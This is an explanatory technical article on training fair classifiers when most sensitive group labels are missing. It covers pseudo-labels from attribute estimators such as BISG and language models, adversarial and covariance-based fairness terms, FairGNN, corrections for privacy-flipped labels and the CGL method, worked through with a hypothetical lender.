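# Enforcing fairness with inferred sensitive attributes: pseudo-labels, adversarial training and covariance penalties

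## Fairness criteria and missing group labels

Fairness-aware machine learning tries to keep automated decisions, such as those about loans or jobs, from disadvantaging some social groups. Most methods measure how a model treats people who differ in a sensitive attribute, a characteristic such as race, sex or religion on which decisions should not depend, and adjust the model until the treatment is similar. This comparison requires a group label for each person in the training data, but organisations often have labels for only a small fraction of those people. One response is to train a second model on that fraction, use it to predict everyone else's group, and enforce fairness using these predictions, called pseudo-labels.

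*FairSplit* (2026) tests how much its fairness method for classifiers depends on group labels. On a set of face photographs, ordinary training left a gap of 52.8 between groups on a standard measure, demographic parity (defined below). The method reduced the gap to 21.8 with 10% of the group labels missing and to 28.0 with 30% missing. With randomly shuffled labels, it did no better than ordinary training. Wrong labels did more harm than missing ones, and flipping 30% of the labels eliminated the improvement. Filling in missing labels with guesses is therefore risky, because some of the guesses will be wrong.

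Missing group labels are normal in industry. Andrus, Spitzer and colleagues (2020), in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand*, interviewed 38 people working on or near algorithmic fairness at 26 organisations, and almost all described access to demographic data as a significant barrier. Companies that gathered their own data usually had age and gender, but few outside employment, healthcare and parts of finance had race. A product manager at a social media company said that people ask "Where's race?" every time the company does one of these assessments.

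Group labels may be missing because the law restricts their collection. With few exceptions, US lenders may not ask about an applicant's race, religion or sex unless another rule requires it, according to *V-7 Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA)* (2024), a chapter of the examination manual of the FDIC, a US bank regulator. Privacy teams also resist storing data that a product does not need. Labelling costs money, particularly for images, where someone has to look at each picture and add the group by hand. Many people also prefer not to disclose this information. Andrus and colleagues heard from a participant in finance that optional surveys get very low response rates, and Dai and Wang (2021), in *Say No to the Discrimination*, cite a figure of 14% for the share of teenage Facebook users who make their complete profile public.

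### A lender with 200 labels

A hypothetical lender has 100,000 applicants. The sensitive attribute s takes only the values 0 and 1 in this example, with 40,000 applicants in group 1 (s = 1) and 60,000 in group 0 (s = 0), but the lender knows the group of only 200. It approves 30% of group 1 (12,000 people) and 50% of group 0 (30,000 people).

The lender also has an estimator, a model that guesses each applicant's group. It assigns 80% of the true members of group 1 (32,000 people) and 10% of the other applicants (6,000 people) to group 1. It therefore misses 8,000 members and wrongly includes 6,000 non-members, for a total of 14,000 errors. The lender could not calculate most of these figures because it does not know applicants' true groups. The example includes them so that readers can check what each method actually achieves.

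The parity gap is the absolute difference between the two groups' approval rates:

|0.30 − 0.50| = 0.20, or 20 percentage points.

This calculation uses true groups, so 20 points is the true gap. The same calculation with pseudo-labels gives a proxy gap, which can differ from the true gap.

### Two criteria

Write ŷ for the classifier's prediction, with ŷ = 1 for approval, and y for the true outcome, with y = 1 for an applicant who would repay. Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires the same approval rate in both groups:

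P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0)

The vertical bar means "among people with", so the left side is the probability of approval among members of group 1. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, proposed a different condition, equal opportunity, which looks only at people whose true outcome is positive:

P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 1) = P(ŷ = 1 | y = 1, s = 0)

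For a lender, this means applicants who would repay have the same chance of a loan whichever group they are in. The condition does not restrict how the lender treats applicants who would default. For either criterion, the usual measure of unfairness is the absolute difference between the two sides.

If 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0 would repay a loan, a lender that predicted repayment perfectly would satisfy equal opportunity but have a demographic parity gap of 20 percentage points. Requiring demographic parity would therefore rule out this perfect model. The lender could close the gap by refusing some good payers in group 0, which would violate equal opportunity, or by approving some future defaulters in group 1, which would satisfy both criteria but reduce accuracy.

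Hardt and colleagues raise another objection to demographic parity, drawn from earlier work by Dwork and others. A lender could choose carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, and still satisfy the criterion if it approved the same percentage of applicants from each group. This can happen without ill will if the lender has little data on one of the groups.

Equal opportunity also has a weakness because it relies on y. A lender observes repayment only for people to whom it lent, and in other fields the recorded outcome may be a past human decision. If that decision was biased, a model can satisfy equal opportunity and still reproduce the bias. In *Fairness Constraints*, Zafar, Valera and colleagues (2017) consider proportional outcomes well suited to data that record biased decisions, but think they may mislead when there is a reliable record of the right answer. The choice between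 the criteria therefore depends a good deal on how much one trusts the outcome data. The loan example includes no repayment figures, so only its parity gap can be calculated.

### Why deleting the attribute does not help

Hardt and colleagues reject "fairness through unawareness", which means removing s from the data and training as usual, because other features can usually be used to predict s. A feature that stands in for an unobserved sensitive attribute is called a proxy. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), written from inside the lending industry, gives postcodes, surnames and occupations as examples. If past approvals favoured group 0 and postcode predicts group, a classifier trained on those approvals will use postcode and carry the old disparity into new decisions.

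Lenders do look for proxies. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 people involved in US fair lending and found that institutions review features one by one, often sorting them into green, yellow and red lists. This catches the obvious cases, but it has limits:

- A feature can reveal a lot about a few people and very little on average. Sharma's example is a yes/no variable that is "no" for every non-member and "yes" for some members. Its overall correlation with the group may be low, yet a "yes" settles the matter.
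- Several features can reveal the group together when none of them does so alone. Sharma, following earlier work by Weerts and others, calls these complex proxies. A review of single features can miss them.
- Many proxies are also legitimately informative. The length of someone's credit history says something about how they handle credit, and it also says something about their age. Removing it makes the model less accurate.

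*Demographic parity in regression and classification within the unawareness framework* (2024) recounts that researchers first conjectured, and later proved for classification, that models required to satisfy demographic parity without using the sensitive attribute implicitly rely on estimates of it. So forbidding the attribute does not keep group information out of the model, and may only mean that the model uses a less accurate version of it.

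A person's friends are also a proxy for sensitive attributes, because people tend to connect with people like themselves. This tendency is strong in Dai and Wang's Pokec-z dataset, which covers 67,797 users of a Slovak social network and treats region as the sensitive attribute. About 95% of the links (842,961 of 882,765) join two users from the same region, compared with the roughly 54% expected if users had formed links without regard to region.

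Deletion has one more cost, which is that a lender without group labels cannot measure its own gap.

### All, few or none

What a lender can do about the gap depends on how many labels it has.

If a lender knows every applicant's group, it can apply the standard methods. US mortgage lenders are in this position, since federal law requires them to collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. Bogen, Rieke and Ahmed (2019), in *Awareness in Practice*, contrast them with other US consumer lenders, which the law largely prohibits from collecting the same data. The authors found no obvious reason for the difference and attributed it to the separate histories of the two laws.

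Those other lenders often don't know anyone's group, so some turn to outside statistics. Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG) estimates race from surname and place of residence, and Black and colleagues report that a paper from the US consumer finance regulator gave many companies a tacit path to using it for testing. Researchers have also developed training methods that use no group information. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025) report in their survey, *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, that many of these methods give extra weight to the people the model currently serves worst. Such methods can focus on outliers instead of a disadvantaged group, and improving results for the worst-off does not necessarily narrow the parity gap.

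We are interested in the case in between, where the lender knows the groups of only a few people, perhaps from an optional survey that 200 answered. *Learning Fair Classifiers with Partially Annotated Group Labels* (Jung, Chun and Moon, 2021) formally defines this setting and tests the simplest approach, which is to run a standard fairness method on the labelled people and ignore everyone else. On a set of face photographs with group labels for 10% of the images, this produced a less fair classifier than training on all the images with no fairness method, because the harm from discarding 90% of the data outweighed the benefit of the fairness method.

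That result is the main reason to consider pseudo-labels, which let the fairness method use everyone's data. *Fair Dataset Distillation via Cross-Group Barycenter Alignment* (2026), on compressing training sets without making them less fair, tests pseudo-labels with as few as 5% of the true labels known. Accuracy and fairness both suffer as the known share shrinks, but the results remain less biased than those of the baseline without a fairness component. Dai and Wang use the known groups of only 200 of the 67,797 users in Pokec-z, or 0.3%, which is close to the 0.2% in the loan example.

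### Three models

Training on pseudo-labels usually involves up to three models. It is important to keep track of what information each of them receives:

| Model | Input | What it learns from | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimator | A person's features, and their links to others if the data include links | The 200 known groups | A pseudo-label ŝ for each of the other 99,800 people |
| Classifier | The same kinds of features and links | Past outcomes y, plus a fairness term | A representation h, then a prediction ŷ |
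| Adversary | Only h, or in some versions only ŷ | Known groups and pseudo-labels | A guess at the person's group |

The representation h is the vector of numbers that the classifier computes for a person just before its final prediction. The adversary is trained to predict the person's group from h, while the classifier is trained to produce representations that make the adversary fail. If even a capable adversary does no better than chance, h contains little usable information about the group labels used to train the adversary, most of which are guesses.

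The classifier does not take s or ŝ as input. Group labels affect it only through the fairness term during training, so the lender can decide on a new applicant without knowing or guessing that person's group. Zafar and colleagues emphasise this property in their method because the law in many settings prohibits basing a decision directly on the attribute.

Dai and Wang's system, FairGNN, combines all three models with a covariance penalty. They keep the estimator and the classifier as separate networks because the estimator needs a representation full of the group information that the classifier's representation must leave out.

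### Covariance, conditional independence and graph neural networks

Covariance measures whether two quantities tend to rise and fall together. For each person, take the distance of s from its average and the distance of ŷ from its average, and multiply them. The covariance is the average of these products. With E for "average over everyone", this is:

Cov(s, ŷ) = E[(s − E[s]) (ŷ − E[ŷ])] = E[sŷ] − E[s] E[ŷ]

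In the loan example, 40% of applicants are in group 1 and the lender approves 42% of all applicants. If group and approval were independent, 0.40 × 0.42 = 16.8% of applicants would be approved members of group 1. The actual figure is 12%. The covariance is the difference, 0.120 − 0.168 = −0.048, which is negative because group 1 gets fewer approvals than its size would suggest. A covariance of zero would mean that the average prediction was the same in both groups, but the groups could still differ in other ways, such as how widely the predictions spread around that average.

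Two quantities are independent if knowing one tells you nothing about the other. Demographic parity requires ŷ to be independent of s. Conditional independence is independence within a subset of people. For example, group 1 has 40,000 true members, of whom the estimator labels 32,000 correctly and 8,000 incorrectly. If the lender approves 30% of each set, then knowing the pseudo-label tells you nothing more about approval once you know the true group. Across all applicants, the pseudo-label and approval are still related, because both are related to the true group.

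Much of the theory of pseudo-labels rests on a condition of this kind:

P(ŝ, h | s) = P(ŝ | s) P(h | s)

Under the independent-error assumption, the pseudo-label is unrelated to the classifier's representation, and therefore to its prediction, among people of the same true group. The estimator can make many mistakes, provided that their frequency within each true group does not depend on how the classifier treats people.

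A graph neural network (GNN) is a neural network for data in which people are linked. An ordinary network computes h from a person's own features. Each layer of a GNN updates a person's vector by combining it with the vectors of the people they are linked to, so h reflects the person's friends after one layer and also friends of friends after two.

When most links join people of the same group, this mixing pulls the vectors of group members closer together. Dai and Wang measured the effect on Pokec-z, where the task was to predict a user's field of work. A network without access to the links was 65.3% accurate and had a parity gap of 3.8 points, while a standard GNN was 70.2% accurate and had a gap of 9.9 points. Because friends tend to belong to the same group, the same links can also make the estimator more accurate at inferring a person's missing group label.

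## Training an attribute estimator from few labels

The estimator learns from the few people whose group the lender knows, so its quality depends partly on who they are. The safest way to choose them is at random. If the lender randomly selects 200 of its 100,000 applicants and all of them answer, about 80 will belong to group 1 and 120 to group 0, and they will resemble the other applicants except for chance differences. An optional survey doesn't ensure this resemblance, because people who answer may differ from people who don't.

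In *Learning Fair Graph Neural Networks with Limited and Private Sensitive Attribute Information*, the journal version of their FairGNN paper, Dai and Wang randomly selected the people with known groups separately from the people with known outcomes, so a person could be in one set without being in the other. A lender could likewise ask today's applicants about their group without waiting to see whether they repay. Dai and Wang also varied the number of people with known groups in Pokec-z from 200 to 2,500, and the final classifier's parity gap was about as small with 200 as with 2,500.

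With so few labels, though, the lender can hardly check the estimator's accuracy. Suppose the lender trains the estimator on 150 people and keeps 50 for testing. About 20 will belong to group 1. If the estimator correctly identifies 80% of them, the standard error of that figure is about 9 percentage points, so the lender could not reliably tell this estimator from one that identifies only 65%.

Training itself is ordinary supervised learning. For each labelled person v, the estimator computes ŝ_v, the probability that v belongs to group 1. Dai and Wang train it to minimise the cross-entropy loss over the n labelled people:

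L_E = −(1/n) Σ [s_v log ŝ_v + (1 − s_v) log(1 − ŝ_v)]

Only one of the two terms contributes to the sum for each person, because s_v is either 1 or 0. A member of group 1 adds −log 0.9 = 0.11 if the estimator gives them a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives them 0.1. Confident mistakes therefore add far more to the sum than hesitant ones.

### Features and links

The estimator may use any information that helps predict the group, provided the lender can lawfully process it. This can include a surname, which few lenders would want in the classifier.

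On Pokec-z, Dai and Wang compared an estimator that used only each person's own profile with a graph neural network that also used links between people. They measured the area under the ROC curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen member of group 1 gets a higher score than a randomly chosen member of group 0. The profile-only estimator had an AUC of 0.69 and the graph network 0.80, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The final classifier was only slightly less fair with the weaker estimator.

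Links help even when few labels are available, because the network combines a person's features with those of their friends and does not require the friends' group labels. Pokec-z has about 26 links per person, so with 200 random labels, fewer than one person in ten has a friend with a known group. But if friends mostly come from the same region, 26 profiles provide more information about that region than one does.

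This helps more when people tend to link to others in their own group. In Pokec-n, a second sample from the same social network, 96% of links join people of the same group, compared with about 59% if people had linked at random. Dai and Wang also used a dataset of 403 NBA basketball players linked through Twitter, with US or overseas nationality as the sensitive attribute. In that dataset, 73% of links join players of the same group, compared with 61% at random, so a link is much weaker evidence of a player's group.

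FairGNN's estimator and classifier may use the same profiles and links, but they are separate networks with no shared parameters. Dai and Wang argue that such networks will generally satisfy the independent-error assumption. This argument is weak because two separate networks can still rely on the same feature. If that feature leads the estimator to label some members of group 1 as group 0, and the classifier to treat them like group 0, the estimator's errors will be related to the classifier's decisions.

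### Names and addresses

For race in the United States, a lender can build an estimator without any labels of its own. BISG combines census statistics on surnames with statistics on where people live. Write r for a racial group, n for a surname and g for an area. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula, here with n for the surname:

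P(r | n, g) = P(r | n) P(g | r) / Σ P(r′ | n) P(g | r′)

The sum in the denominator runs over all groups r′ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. P(r | n) is the share of people with the surname who belong to group r. P(g | r) is the share of group r that lives in area g. It is easily confused with the share of the area's residents who belong to group r.

In an invented example with only two groups, 30% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group 1. The applicant's area is home to 0.4% of all group 1 members and 0.1% of all group 0 members.

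- Group 1: 0.30 × 0.004 = 0.0012
- Group 0: 0.70 × 0.001 = 0.0007
- Probability of group 1: 0.0012 / (0.0012 + 0.0007) = 0.63

The surname alone suggested group 0, but adding the address makes group 1 more likely. An extension called BIFSG also uses the first name, multiplying each product by P(f | r), the share of group r with first name f. If 0.2% of group 1 and 0.5% of group 0 have this applicant's first name, the probability of group 1 falls to 0.41.

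Multiplying the probabilities this way is valid only if surname and place are independent given race, meaning that among people of the same race, surname does not help predict where someone lives. Xin and colleagues call this assumption strong and often implausible, since relatives who share a surname may live near one another. For example, if a large White family with a surname more common among Black Americans lived in a mostly Black district, BISG would probably label its members Black, even if most people with that surname in the district were White.

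BISG also needs data that few countries have. In *ℓBISG*, Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) note that the US census table covers only surnames with at least 100 bearers and a few racial categories. Their alternative starts from lists of names typical of each group, which an expert or a language model can write. The lists alone are not enough because they ignore group sizes. For example, the Asian list includes "Lee", but most Florida voters with that surname are White or Black.

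The method corrects for this with geography. It clusters similar names and compares each cluster's share of an area's residents with the area's group makeup. Suppose a cluster accounts for 5% of residents in areas where everyone belongs to group A, and 1% where everyone belongs to group B. An evenly mixed area should then have about 3%. The method works backwards from many areas with different mixes to estimate how common the cluster is within each group, even if no area is homogeneous. On US voter files, Chasalow and colleagues found it about as accurate as BISG. The method still assumes that, within each group, names are independent of places.

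### Error rates by group

North Carolina records voters' self-reported race, so its voter file can be used to test tools that infer race. *Who Gets Counted?* (Pipal, Wack and Vogel, 2026) compares older tools with language models on 17,998 of these voters. The table gives the percentage of voters in each group whom each tool labelled correctly, counting a missing label as an error. Ethnicolr, rethnicity and pyethnicity are neural networks that were trained on voter files and read names as sequences of letters.

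| Estimator | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census surnames only | 95.7 | 16.6 | 79.2 | 61.4 |
| BISG with census tract | 88.0 | 62.5 | 78.1 | 62.1 |
| ethnicolr | 95.1 | 37.0 | 81.3 | 51.4 |
| rethnicity | 66.3 | 71.5 | 79.2 | 80.5 |
| pyethnicity | 87.7 | 64.1 | 84.8 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 81.4 | 44.4 | 85.1 | 75.8 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.5 | 16.8 | 77.2 | 62.8 |

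Most of these tools do much better on White voters than on Black voters. Unequal group sizes are one reason. When a name is ambiguous, an estimator that minimises its average error will favour the larger group, so it makes more mistakes on the smaller group.

Rebalancing the training data can counteract this. The lender could give each labelled member of group 1 a weight of 1.25 and each member of group 0 a weight of 0.83, so that the 80 people in group 1 count for as much as the 120 in group 0. Rethnicity's developer rebalanced its training data, which may be why, in the table, it identifies almost twice as many Black voters as ethnicolr but gets a third of White voters wrong. Rebalancing also distorts the probabilities. With the lender's weights, the estimated odds of belonging to group 1 rise by half for everyone, so an applicant with a true probability of 40% gets an estimate of 50%.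 A lender that wants to use the probabilities has to undo this shift.

Overall accuracy doesn't show the trade-off. When Pipal and colleagues weighted the groups by their shares of the US population, ethnicolr was 82.2% accurate and rethnicity 70.4%. A lender choosing by this figure would pick ethnicolr, even though it fails to identify 63% of Black voters as Black.

An error rate also depends on whether it is calculated over the people given a label or over the people who belong to the group. Xin and colleagues applied BIFSG to 1.85 million North Carolina voters and report accuracies of 73.9% for Black voters and 86.1% for White voters. Their counts show that these are the shares of people *labelled* Black or White who belonged to that group. BIFSG correctly labelled about 65% of the voters who were actually Black and about 91% of those who were actually White, and it labelled 6.6% of White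 voters as Black. The lender's estimator finds 80% of group 1 and wrongly includes 10% of group 0, so it finds a larger share of its target group but has a higher rate of false inclusions.

### Language models

A language model can guess race from a name without being trained for the task, because the text it learned from mentions many people together with their background. Dasanaike (2026), in *Large Language Models Naively Recover Ethnicity from Individual Records*, gave six models the full names and counties of 10,000 voters in Florida and 10,000 in North Carolina, with equal numbers from four racial groups. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, labelled 81.7% of Black voters in Florida correctly, compared with 48.8% for BISG using surname and county. The gap was much smaller for White voters, at 88.4% and 86.8%. Much of the advantage comes from first names. Without them, GPT-4o's overall accuracy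 in Florida fell by almost 9 points. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini did no better than BISG on Black voters, labelling only 48.9% correctly.

Pipal and colleagues' results are less favourable. Claude Haiku 4.5 was right about 89.3% of the voters it labelled, but it labelled only half of all the voters and only a quarter of Black voters. For the rest it mostly refused or answered "Unknown". On the voters that both tools labelled, pyethnicity was slightly more accurate, at 90.0%, so Haiku's high accuracy came largely from skipping the hard names.

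The two studies disagree most about Black voters in North Carolina. Gemini 3 Flash identified 80% of them in one study, and Gemini 2.5 Flash identified 44% in the other. The newer model may be better, but the instructions also differed. Dasanaike asked for one of a fixed set of categories, while Pipal and colleagues allowed "Unknown" and described the voters as academic authors. Dasanaike also supplied the county, but this probably explains little of the gap, because adding it raised Gemini's accuracy by only about one point in a smaller test by Pipal and colleagues. Neither study shows that a language model beats the best specialised tool, because Dasanaike did not include pyethnicity.

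A small labelled set can make these guesses more accurate. Pipal and colleagues measured how often a model gave each answer for each racial group in one half of their sample, then used those rates to update the BISG probabilities in the other half. Accuracy rose from 74.1% to between 77.9% and 79.4%, depending on the model. Haiku's refusals also helped, because they were more common for some groups than for others. A lender with only 200 labels would estimate these rates much less precisely.

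Guesses about sex are accurate for some populations and poor for others. Every tool that Pipal and colleagues tried was right for at least 97% of the cited political scientists it labelled. Chinese names written in Latin letters are much harder, since both men and women use many of them. On 10,000 such names, chosen to include many ambiguous ones, the name service Genderize.io matched the majority sex for 70.4% of those it labelled. Gemini reached 87.7% but labelled only 28.4% of the names. In *Gender Disparities in StackOverflow's Community-Based Question Answering* (2026), the language model LLaMA-3-8B had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed members and false inclusions, of 94% for men and 78% for women.

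### Labels from another population

A lender entering a new market may have group labels only for its old customers. The simplest approach is to train the estimator on those customers and apply it to the new applicants, but an estimator can lose accuracy when the population changes. Rethnicity was trained on US voters, and in Pipal and colleagues' tests its accuracy fell from 73.7% on North Carolina voters to 55.8% on an international sample of authors. The size of the drop is uncertain because the author sample was small and deliberately included hard cases. Another estimator, Ethnicolr, was slightly more accurate on the authors than on the voters.

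Liang, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Fair Classification via Domain Adaptation*, try to adapt the estimator during training. Their system, FairDA, adds a domain classifier, a model trained to predict from the estimator's internal representation whether a person comes from the old or new population. The estimator learns to predict which group each person in the old population belongs to while making the domain classifier fail, so it should rely on patterns that both populations share. FairDA then uses the estimator's guesses for the new population to train a fair classifier there, with a second adversary.

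The theory assumes that the two populations differ only in the sizes of their groups, so within each group, features must have the same distribution in both populations. But if one population has more members of group 1, any representation that reveals group membership also helps the domain classifier tell the populations apart. Hiding the population from the classifier can therefore mean discarding information about the group. Liang and colleagues propose estimating the new population's group sizes during training to allow for the difference.

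The FairDA experiments split existing datasets in two. In one experiment on predicting reoffending, sex labels were available for 881 people under 24, and the goal was to treat men and women alike among 4,397 older people. The parity gap fell from 12.8 points with ordinary training to 5.0, and accuracy fell from 67.7% to 66.1%. In five other experiments the gap fell by between 2 and 6 points, although accuracy fell by 6 points in one of them.

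Most of the improvement in the reoffending experiment did not depend on adaptation. Training the estimator on the younger people and applying it unchanged already reduced the parity gap to 6.2 points, and the further reduction from adaptation was within the variation between runs. Adaptation made a clearer difference to the equal opportunity gap, which was 7.7 points without it and 4.2 with it.

### Labels with deliberate errors

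Some people might reveal their group if nobody could be sure that the recorded answer was true. Local differential privacy creates this uncertainty by randomly changing some answers on people's own devices before sending them to the lender. The privacy budget ε sets the strength of the protection. Any recorded answer may be at most e^ε times as likely for a member of one group as for a member of the other.

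For a sensitive attribute with two values, the device can meet this condition by flipping the true answer with probability

ρ = 1 / (e^ε + 1)

At ε = 1 the probability of a flip is about 0.27, so roughly 27 people in 100 have a false answer on record. The probability rises to 0.38 at ε = 0.5 and to 0.5 at ε = 0, where the recorded answers are random. A smaller ε therefore means more privacy. Dai and Wang's journal paper says that a larger ε gives the stronger guarantee, but this contradicts its own formula, in which flips become rarer as ε grows.

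Suppose the lender collects its 200 answers at ε = 1. About 58 of the 80 true members of group 1 will be recorded as members, along with about 32 of the 120 non-members, so over a third of the recorded members are false. An estimator trained on these records in the usual way learns to predict the recorded answer, so it should give a probability of only 0.73 even for someone certain to belong to group 1.

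NT-FairGNN, Dai and Wang's extension of FairGNN, corrects the loss for these errors. The lender knows ρ, so it can write down the probability of each recorded answer for each true group:

| | True group 1 | True group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded as 1 | 1 − ρ | ρ |
| Recorded as 0 | ρ | 1 − ρ |

The estimator still computes ŝ_v, the probability that person v truly belongs to group 1. Before calculating the loss, the method converts this into the probability that the record says 1:

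(1 − ρ) ŝ_v + ρ (1 − ŝ_v)

It then applies the cross-entropy loss to the converted probability and the recorded answer. If the estimator gives someone a 0.9 chance of belonging to group 1, the chance of a recorded 1 at ε = 1 is 0.68. If the recorded answer is 0, the loss is 1.15 instead of the 2.30 it would be without the correction, because the correction allows for the record being false. With unlimited data, the corrected loss leads to the same estimator as true labels would, provided that ρ is not exactly one half.

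The correction removes the systematic error but cannot restore the lost information. At ε = 1, the lender would need nearly five times as many flipped answers as true ones to estimate group 1's share of applicants with the same precision. Privacy is worth this loss only if it persuades many more people to answer. Dai and Wang assume it does, and raise the number of known group labels on the two Pokec datasets from 200 to 1,000 for these experiments.

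With 0% to 40% of the answers flipped, NT-FairGNN's parity and equal opportunity gaps stayed below 2 points, while FairGNN, which treats the recorded answers as true, became less fair as the flips increased. The correction helped less when more people supplied answers. With 200 labels and no flips, the two systems had almost the same gaps, as expected, because the corrected loss equals the ordinary loss when there are no flips.

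A lender may also hold a mixture of true and flipped answers without knowing how often the flips occurred. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *When Fairness Meets Privacy*, address this case with a system called FairSP:

1. Train a model to predict the recorded answer, using only people with flipped answers.
2. Apply it to people whose true group is known, and average its predictions within each group. If it gives the true members of group 1 an average probability of 0.73 that the record says 1, the estimated flip rate for that group is 0.27.
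3. Train the estimator on everyone, with the ordinary loss for true answers and the corrected loss for flipped ones.

The improvement was modest. In predicting high income from census data, with 20% true answers and ε = 1, ordinary training gave a parity gap of 9.3 points between men and women. Removing the recorded sex from the inputs reduced the gap to 8.4, adversarial training that treated all answers as true reduced it to 8.0, and FairSP reduced it to 7.5. Chen and colleagues also report fairly stable results with only 0.02% true answers, or about five people in this dataset. That is too few to estimate a flip rate precisely, so the estimated correction probably does not explain this result.

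Chen and colleagues acknowledge that local differential privacy does not fully protect people against inferences from their other data. An applicant's recorded answer may be deniable, but the estimator can still predict their group from their postcode and occupation.

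## Turning estimates into pseudo-labels

The estimator gives each applicant a probability of belonging to group 1, and the lender has to decide how the fairness term should use it. For an applicant with a probability of 0.6, there are five main options:

- A hard label treats the applicant as a full member of group 1.
- A soft label counts the applicant as 0.6 of a member of group 1 and 0.4 of a member of group 0.
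- With a confidence threshold of, say, 0.8, the lender gives hard labels to people above it and drops everyone else, including this applicant, from the training data.
- With random labels, the lender gives hard labels to people above the threshold and draws a group by lottery for the rest.
- The lender can also leave uncertain people out of the fairness term only. The classifier still learns from this applicant's repayment record, but the fairness term ignores them.

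### How each choice changes the measured gap

Suppose the lender approves 1,000 more applicants, each with a 60% chance of belonging to group 1. If that probability is accurate, about 600 of them belong to group 1 and raise its approval rate by 600 / 40,000 = 1.5 percentage points. The other 400 raise group 0's rate by 400 / 60,000 = 0.67 points, so the true gap narrows by 0.83 points.

With hard labels, all 1,000 count as members of group 1, and the gap seems to narrow by 2.5 points. With soft labels, they count as 600 members and 400 non-members, which gives the right answer. If the lender draws random labels that match the group sizes, 400 count as group 1 and 600 as group 0. Both approval rates then rise by one point, so the measured gap doesn't change. The table repeats the calculation for other probabilities, always dividing by the true group sizes.

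| Chance of belonging to group 1 | True narrowing (points) | Soft labels | Hard labels | Random labels, or left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.83 | 0.83 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 70% | 1.25 | 1.25 | 2.50 | 0 |
| 90% | 2.08 | 2.08 | 2.50 | 0 |

Soft labels are best here only because the probabilities are accurate. If the estimator assigns a 90% probability to people of whom only 70% are members, soft labels give 2.08 instead of the correct 1.25. Many existing fairness methods are also designed to take a single group for each person. For methods that accept probabilities, accurate soft labels can give an unbiased estimate of the covariance. FairGNN is one method that trains on soft labels.

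Based on the table, a lender who has to choose between hard and random labels could use a cut-off of 70%. Above that, the hard label, which counts all these applicants as group 1, is closer to the truth than ignoring them, but below it, ignoring them is closer.

### Random labels for uncertain cases

Jung and colleagues built a method on this idea, called Confidence-based Group Label assignment (CGL). It prepares labels for any fairness method that needs them. For the lender, it would work as follows:

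1. Split the 200 labelled applicants into 160 for training and 40 for validation.
2. Train the estimator on the 160.
3. Try different confidence thresholds τ on the 40. For each one, count the people above τ whose guess is right, plus the people at or below τ whose guess is wrong. Keep the τ with the highest count.
4. Give each of the other 99,800 applicants their most likely group if its probability is above τ. Otherwise, draw a group at random from P(s | y), the mix of groups among labelled people with the same outcome.

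The lender then trains the classifier on all 100,000 applicants with whatever fairness method it prefers.

Suppose again that 40% of group 1 and 60% of group 0 would repay. Among the 200 labelled applicants, 32 members of group 1 and 72 members of group 0 repay. The draw would therefore assign an uncertain applicant who repaid to group 1 with a probability of 32/104, or 31%, and one who defaulted with a probability of 48/96, or 50%. The lender can estimate these rates only from people whose group and outcome it knows.

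The draw depends on y because Jung and colleagues measure unfairness with a version of equal opportunity that compares groups within each outcome. A lender aiming for demographic parity should instead put 40% of uncertain applicants into group 1 regardless of outcome. Otherwise the random labels would still be related to repayment and, through repayment, to approval.

Two propositions support the method. The first is a general form of the 70% cut-off. It assumes two groups and an estimator that knows the true probabilities. Let π be group 1's share of the people with a given outcome, and p the probability that a particular person belongs to group 1. If p is at least one half, a random label gives a better estimate of that person's contribution to the gap than a hard label when

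p < (1 + π) / 2

With π = 0.4, this gives a cut-off of 0.7. For people more likely to belong to group 0, the same reasoning gives 0.8, because group 0 is larger. The result concerns one person at a time. As Jung and colleagues acknowledge, it doesn't prove that the total gap will be more accurate, because errors from hard labels can cancel across many people.

According to the second proposition, giving someone a random label amounts to dropping the fairness constraint for that person. By Bayes' rule, the share of group a's members with outcome y who have features x is

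P(x | a, y) = P(a | x, y) P(x | y) / P(a | y)

A random label replaces P(a | x, y) with P(a | y). The two terms cancel and leave P(x | y), which is the same for every group. The classifier's decision about this person then adds equally to each group's rate, like the 1,000 approvals that raised both rates by one point. In practice the cancellation is only approximate because training uses small batches of people and smoother measures of unfairness, so random labels also add some noise.

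The threshold rule in step 3 doesn't follow from this theory. If the probabilities are accurate and there are only two groups, the more likely group is correct at least half the time at every level of confidence. The count in step 3 is then highest when everyone keeps their hard label, apart from chance variation in the validation set. The rule creates random labels only when the estimator is overconfident or there are more than two groups. Modern neural networks are often overconfident, so the rule can still be useful, but 40 validation cases are very few for choosing a threshold.

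### How well CGL works

The main test used UTKFace, a set of more than 20,000 face photographs. The classifier had to place each person in one of three age bands and treat four ethnic groups alike. For each age band, Jung and colleagues compared how often the classifier was right for each ethnic group, and report the largest difference in any band. The table gives this difference, the opportunity gap, in percentage points when only 10% of the images had group labels. MFD pulls the groups' internal features closer together, FairHSIC penalises statistical dependence between features and group, and LBC reweights the training examples.

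| Training data and labels | MFD | FairHSIC | LBC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled images only | 36.00 | 42.00 | 42.50 |
| All images, random labels for every unlabelled one | 37.25 | 36.50 | 40.75 |
| All images, hard labels | 35.75 | 33.50 | 36.50 |
| All images, CGL | 27.25 | 32.50 | 34.00 |

Ordinary training on all the images, with no fairness method, had a gap of 39.00. When trained on the labelled images alone, FairHSIC and LBC had larger gaps than this, and MFD had a slightly smaller one. CGL with MFD was 8.23 points more accurate than MFD on the labelled images alone, and its gap was 8.75 points smaller. This gap was close to the 24.00 that MFD achieved with every true label.

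CGL's advantage over plain hard labels is less certain. It was 8.5 points with MFD, but only 1 and 2.5 points with the other methods, which is within the variation between runs. In a second test, on predicting blond hair in celebrity photographs with sex known for 10% of them, LBC's gap was 17.5 with CGL and 26.1 with hard labels. But FairHSIC's gap was larger with CGL, at 17.2 compared with 13.6.

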